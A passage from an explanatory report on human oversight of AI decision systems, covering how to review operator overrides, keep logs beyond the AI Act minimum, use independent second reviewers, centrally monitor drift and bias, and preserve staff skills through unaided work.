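| General disagreement | 100 | 35 | 65 | −30 |

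The overrides produced a net gain of 32 right answers. Without the third group, the gain would have been 62. The hospital could leave the first two kinds of override alone and ask for a second opinion on the third. It could also add the missing facts to the model if the same ones keep coming up.

Some outcomes never become known, such as whether a rejected borrower would have repaid a loan. An independent expert can review a sample of these cases without seeing the recommendation or the decision, though experts can be wrong too. Other outcomes take years to emerge, so the organisation may often need to keep its records for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs, within the limits of data protection law.

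A second reviewer can help with the most serious decisions, but only if the two work separately. If each independently catches 40% of errors, together they catch 64%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and trusts it, they still catch only 40%, with twice the work. EDPS describes both arrangements and considers separate assessment better at limiting the influence of the first judgement.

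Individual operators see too few cases to notice a gradual decline in the system's performance or a pattern of discrimination. A central team should therefore track errors, drift and differences between groups, and have the authority to suspend the system. EDPS also recommends regular outside audits of the system's accuracy and of operators' workload, training and dependence on the system. Audits of past decisions find some errors only after those errors have done harm, so the most dangerous cases still need review before a decision takes effect.

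Suspending a system is safe only if people can do the work without it. Staff should handle a random share of cases unaided, in addition to any planted test cases. A radiologist could record a diagnosis for 50 of every 1,000 scans before seeing the AI's answer, so that patients still benefit from its advice. For procedures such as colonoscopy, where a missed growth may be hard to find afterwards, practice on recordings or simulators would be safer. The unaided results would show whether skills are declining and whether the organisation could cope without the system.
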